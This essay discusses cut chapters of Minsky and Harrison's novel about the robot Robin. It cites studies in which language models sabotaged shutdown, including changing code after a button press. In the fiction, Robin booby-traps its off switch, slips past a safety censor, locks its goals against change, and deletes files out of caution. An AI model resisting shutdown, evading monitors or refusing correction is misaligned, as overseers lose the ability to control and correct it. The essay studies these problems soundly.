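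In the most convincing scene in the two chapters, Robin injures Delaney over a game of chess, after a series of repairs that each seemed sensible. Robin feels no malice and has no wish to survive.

Language models have since behaved similarly. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog on patrol acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials, for instance by changing the code after it saw someone press the button. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced such resistance in one model to a misguided attempt to complete its task, much like Robin's defence of the chess game. That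 model stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In Palisade's simulated trials, explicit instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

### The case against fixed rules

Benicoff suggests giving Robin Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Delaney doubts it will work, because Robin finds a loophole in every rule, but he has no better idea. The next morning he installs a censor that checks each action Robin considers and blocks any that might hurt someone.

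When Delaney comes back from lunch, Robin has welded a metal plate over the off switch. Delaney prises the plate off and is almost electrocuted, because Robin has connected the switch to a high-voltage line. The censor had blocked Robin's first attempt to connect it, but after Robin put the plate on, the censor no longer recognised the switch underneath as dangerous.

Delaney responds by giving the censor access to all of Robin's reasoning. The censor can now foresee accidents, and the First Law's clause about inaction obliges it to prevent them. Robin blunts the tools, punches holes in the plastic bags and cuts the electrical cables into short pieces. Then it realises that any hard object could serve as a club, so it joins everything in the lab into a single mass too heavy to lift and finally welds down the welding machine.

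Robin hasn't understood that wrecking the lab would also hurt people, so Delaney decides that the censor must consider psychological injury too. On 25 June, Benicoff asks whether Robin has learned anything about the robbery at Megalobe. It has, but it refuses to tell him, because the answer might disappoint him. When Benicoff says that he will suffer more if he doesn't hear it, the B-brain declares an irreconcilable conflict and deletes the file. It deletes other files that might cause pain and then, since it can't prove that any file is harmless, all the rest.

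Benicoff proposes a rule against self-destruction, like Asimov's Third Law, but Delaney won't try it. "Simple commandments just don't work, once machines become as smart as this," he says.

The events in the lab support him. A censor that understood less than Robin was easy to fool, and one with all of Robin's intelligence followed the rule to conclusions that Delaney would never have accepted. Better definitions of harm might have helped, but each new one gave the censor something else to misjudge.

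Benicoff raises the more basic objection that most people would rather take their chances than lose all their freedom, and he says Robin can't solve its problem until it understands this. If he is right, even a perfect interpretation of the First Law would produce a bad robot, because the law puts safety above things that people value more.

Minsky chose the outcomes, and Delaney is a reckless engineer who installs an untested safety system and goes to lunch while the robot has access to a welder. So the scenes don't prove that no set of rules could work, but they make it hard to believe that three short rules would.

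Asimov might well have agreed. According to Roger Clarke's website, he formulated the laws in 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor who later worked with Harrison. They first appeared in the 1942 story "Runaround", and AMNH's *Revisiting Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* points out that even this story was about the unintended consequences of conflicts between the laws. The scene in which Robin erases itself resembles Asimov's earlier story "Liar!", in which a mind-reading robot lies to spare people's feelings and breaks down when both speaking and silence would hurt them.

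Minsky says the chapters deal with the same problems Asimov explored, "namely, how to keep a robot (or person) from going insane". This is why he and Harrison had wanted to show Asimov the drafts. Asimov died in April 1992, four months before the novel appeared.

Asimov might have preferred the drafts to a tour of Minsky's laboratory. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026), a profile based on a day with Minsky in 1993, reports that Asimov declined to see the robots at MIT because he feared that his imagination "would be weighed down by this boring realism".

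### Copied instincts

Delaney and Benicoff finally consult Snaresbrook, as if Robin were a patient. Delaney tells her that the more Robin learns, the longer it takes to decide anything, and that it often ends up doing nothing. Snaresbrook calls this the "Hamlet syndrome" and says healthy people avoid it because other parts of the brain make most everyday decisions for them.

She gives body temperature as an example. One centre in the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain, cools the body by making it sweat and pant, while a separate centre makes it shiver. Every instinct has its own agency, and evolution has connected these agencies so that an animal that is hungry and cold can choose what to do first.

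Scientists understand only a few of these circuits, but Delaney has millions of wires in his head. He proposes to map his own hypothalamus and copy it into Robin. Snaresbrook finds it strange to duplicate something without knowing how it works. Delaney answers with Alan Turing's remark about future machines: "I suppose we shan't know how they do it." They leave out thirst but give Robin hunger, which it will feel when its fuel cells run low. To map circuits that will also work in emergencies, Snaresbrook has to expose Delaney to extremes of cold, heat, rage and pain.

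By 3 July the breakdowns have stopped. Robin's agencies have learned which other agencies they need, and they resist any process that tries to remove one. Robin has also learned what hurts and can predict what would hurt someone else. It notices that Benicoff looks tired and offers him a chair, which Delaney attributes to "genuine sympathy". But Robin later tells Snaresbrook that it is polite because problems are easier to solve when people cooperate. Minsky never settles which explanation is right. The difference matters because if Robin is polite to get cooperation, its politeness might end when it no longer needs anyone's help.

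Robin still doesn't look for new problems to solve, so Delaney adds programs that combine pieces of earlier successful programs, test the results and build on the best ones. He links these programs to Robin's unused instinct for play. Robin experiences the next two days as 55 years of continuous thought. It convinces Benicoff that it is conscious, then stops in the middle of a sentence about choosing its goals.

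Delaney can't find a fault and is about to erase two days of progress when Robin asks him not to. Robin has moved its goals into memory it cannot alter, because it is afraid of learning. If its values changed so much that everything it now thinks good came to seem bad, it would no longer be itself, and that "might amount to suicide". It explains that people run less risk because their basic goals hardly change after childhood. Robin will discuss this only because it will erase its memory of the conversation afterwards.

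The instincts have made Robin stable from day to day, but they don't help it decide which changes to accept. Delaney says that whenever he installs a constraint, Robin either finds a way to change it or removes its own ability to change.

### Pride and shame

Delaney thinks it might help to give Robin a hidden monitor that guards its highest goals without the rest of its mind knowing. Snaresbrook tells him that he has just described Freud's superego. He loads Freud's collected works into the computer in his head, along with work by several later psychoanalysts, and is convinced within minutes. When she objects that the theory still has no solid evidence after a hundred years, he replies that he can build a superego for Robin whether or not people have one.

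This is a good answer from an engineer. His later argument is much worse. He argues that an agency whose job is to hide would leave little evidence, and Snaresbrook says he is starting to sound like Freud. Minsky himself told Horgan that only his own theories of the mind were better than Freud's.

Robin has its own reason for wanting a superego. It can justify a goal only by showing that the goal serves a higher one. It can't do this for its highest goals, so those will have to come from somewhere else.

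For people, Delaney finds the source in "an old book by an MIT professor", which is obviously Minsky's joke about himself. A baby who wants to fill a cup with water fails with a fork and succeeds with a spoon. Success teaches her to use a spoon next time, but it can't teach her whether filling cups is worth doing. Delaney says children learn this from pride and shame, which they feel only when someone they are attached to praises or blames them. Pride makes the goal itself seem worthy, and shame makes it seem wrong.

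Most of this theory is in *The Society of Mind*. In the section *Attachment-Learning*, Minsky argues that a child scolded by a stranger learns not to pursue a goal in that situation, but the same scolding from a parent can teach the child that "I ought not to want to achieve that goal at all!" He adds that, as far as he knows, the theory is new. In *Attachment Simplifies*, he argues that a child can't invent a coherent set of values alone and needs existing models, preferably not too many. *Attachment-Images* connects the idea to Freud's view that children absorb their parents' values.

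But none of these sections pairs pride with shame, mentions the fork and spoon, or uses the chapter's name for the theory, "attachment-elevator". These details are closer to *The Emotion Machine*, which Minsky published in 2006. *Attachments and Goals* (Minsky, 2005), a draft from the previous year, describes a girl who tries to fill a cup with mud, first with a fork and then with a spoon. Her mother's praise makes her proud and "elevates" her goal, while her mother's reproach makes her ashamed of it. Minsky also explains that a stranger's praise should have less effect, because otherwise anyone could use praise to change a child's goals and make the child do whatever they wanted. He admits that nobody has yet shown which parts of the brain are involved.

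The cut chapter therefore records the theory at a stage between the two books. It also applies the theory rather oddly, since Delaney and Snaresbrook plan to give Robin a finished set of values instead of letting it learn them from people it loves, as a child does. Snaresbrook chooses Delaney as the model because so much of Robin's mind already comes from his. He protests that he is obsessive, intolerant and brain-damaged. Robin replies that it already holds the necessary data and needs only to connect Delaney's memories to the feelings that go with them. It expects to become "as stable as Brian himself", though the end of the novel gives reason to doubt his stability.

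### The book Minsky planned

Minsky doesn't appear to have published *Robopsychology*, the book he planned to make from the rest of his material. The selected bibliography at MIT includes the cut chapters but no book of that name.

*The Emotion Machine* is probably the closest thing to *Robopsychology*. It is mostly about people, but Minsky told Discover that it was "actually a plan for how to build a machine". It also uses the chapter's central example and two of the authorities Delaney consults, the psychiatrist John Bowlby and the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. But nothing shows that Minsky set out to write *Robopsychology* and changed the title, and he could easily have reused a favourite example without following the plan for that book.

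Minsky may also have become less keen on explaining his ideas through fiction. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that psychology might not be "the kind of thing that can be explained by good stories". He was talking about how to organise a book on the mind, and worried that a plot would tie everything to one big idea that was probably wrong.

### Whether the chapters would have helped

Clive Davidson complained in the *Guardian* that Delaney builds the robot's intelligence too easily. This may be a little unfair even to the published book, which suggests some trial and error. According to the fan site TV Tropes, Sven's name is a distortion of "Seven", because he is the seventh version Delaney develops, with memories of all the earlier ones.

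The missing chapters would have answered part of Davidson's objection. They describe about ten breakdowns, most with a cause the reader can follow, and show that a machine can know a great deal without knowing how to use it. After reading about Robin welding the laboratory together, a reader would find it harder to call the robot's intelligence effortless.

But the chapters would also have given Davidson new grounds for complaint. Many of Delaney's repairs take him only a few minutes. He gets Robin's common sense from a database and its instincts from his own brain, and he leaves most of the remaining work to programs that improve themselves over a weekend. Afterwards he understands perhaps ten percent of what is in the machine. Minsky may have intended this, given the remark he borrows from Turing, but it makes building a mind look even quicker. Minsky also doesn't show whether the final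 repair works, because Chapter 26B ends with Robin about to install its own superego.
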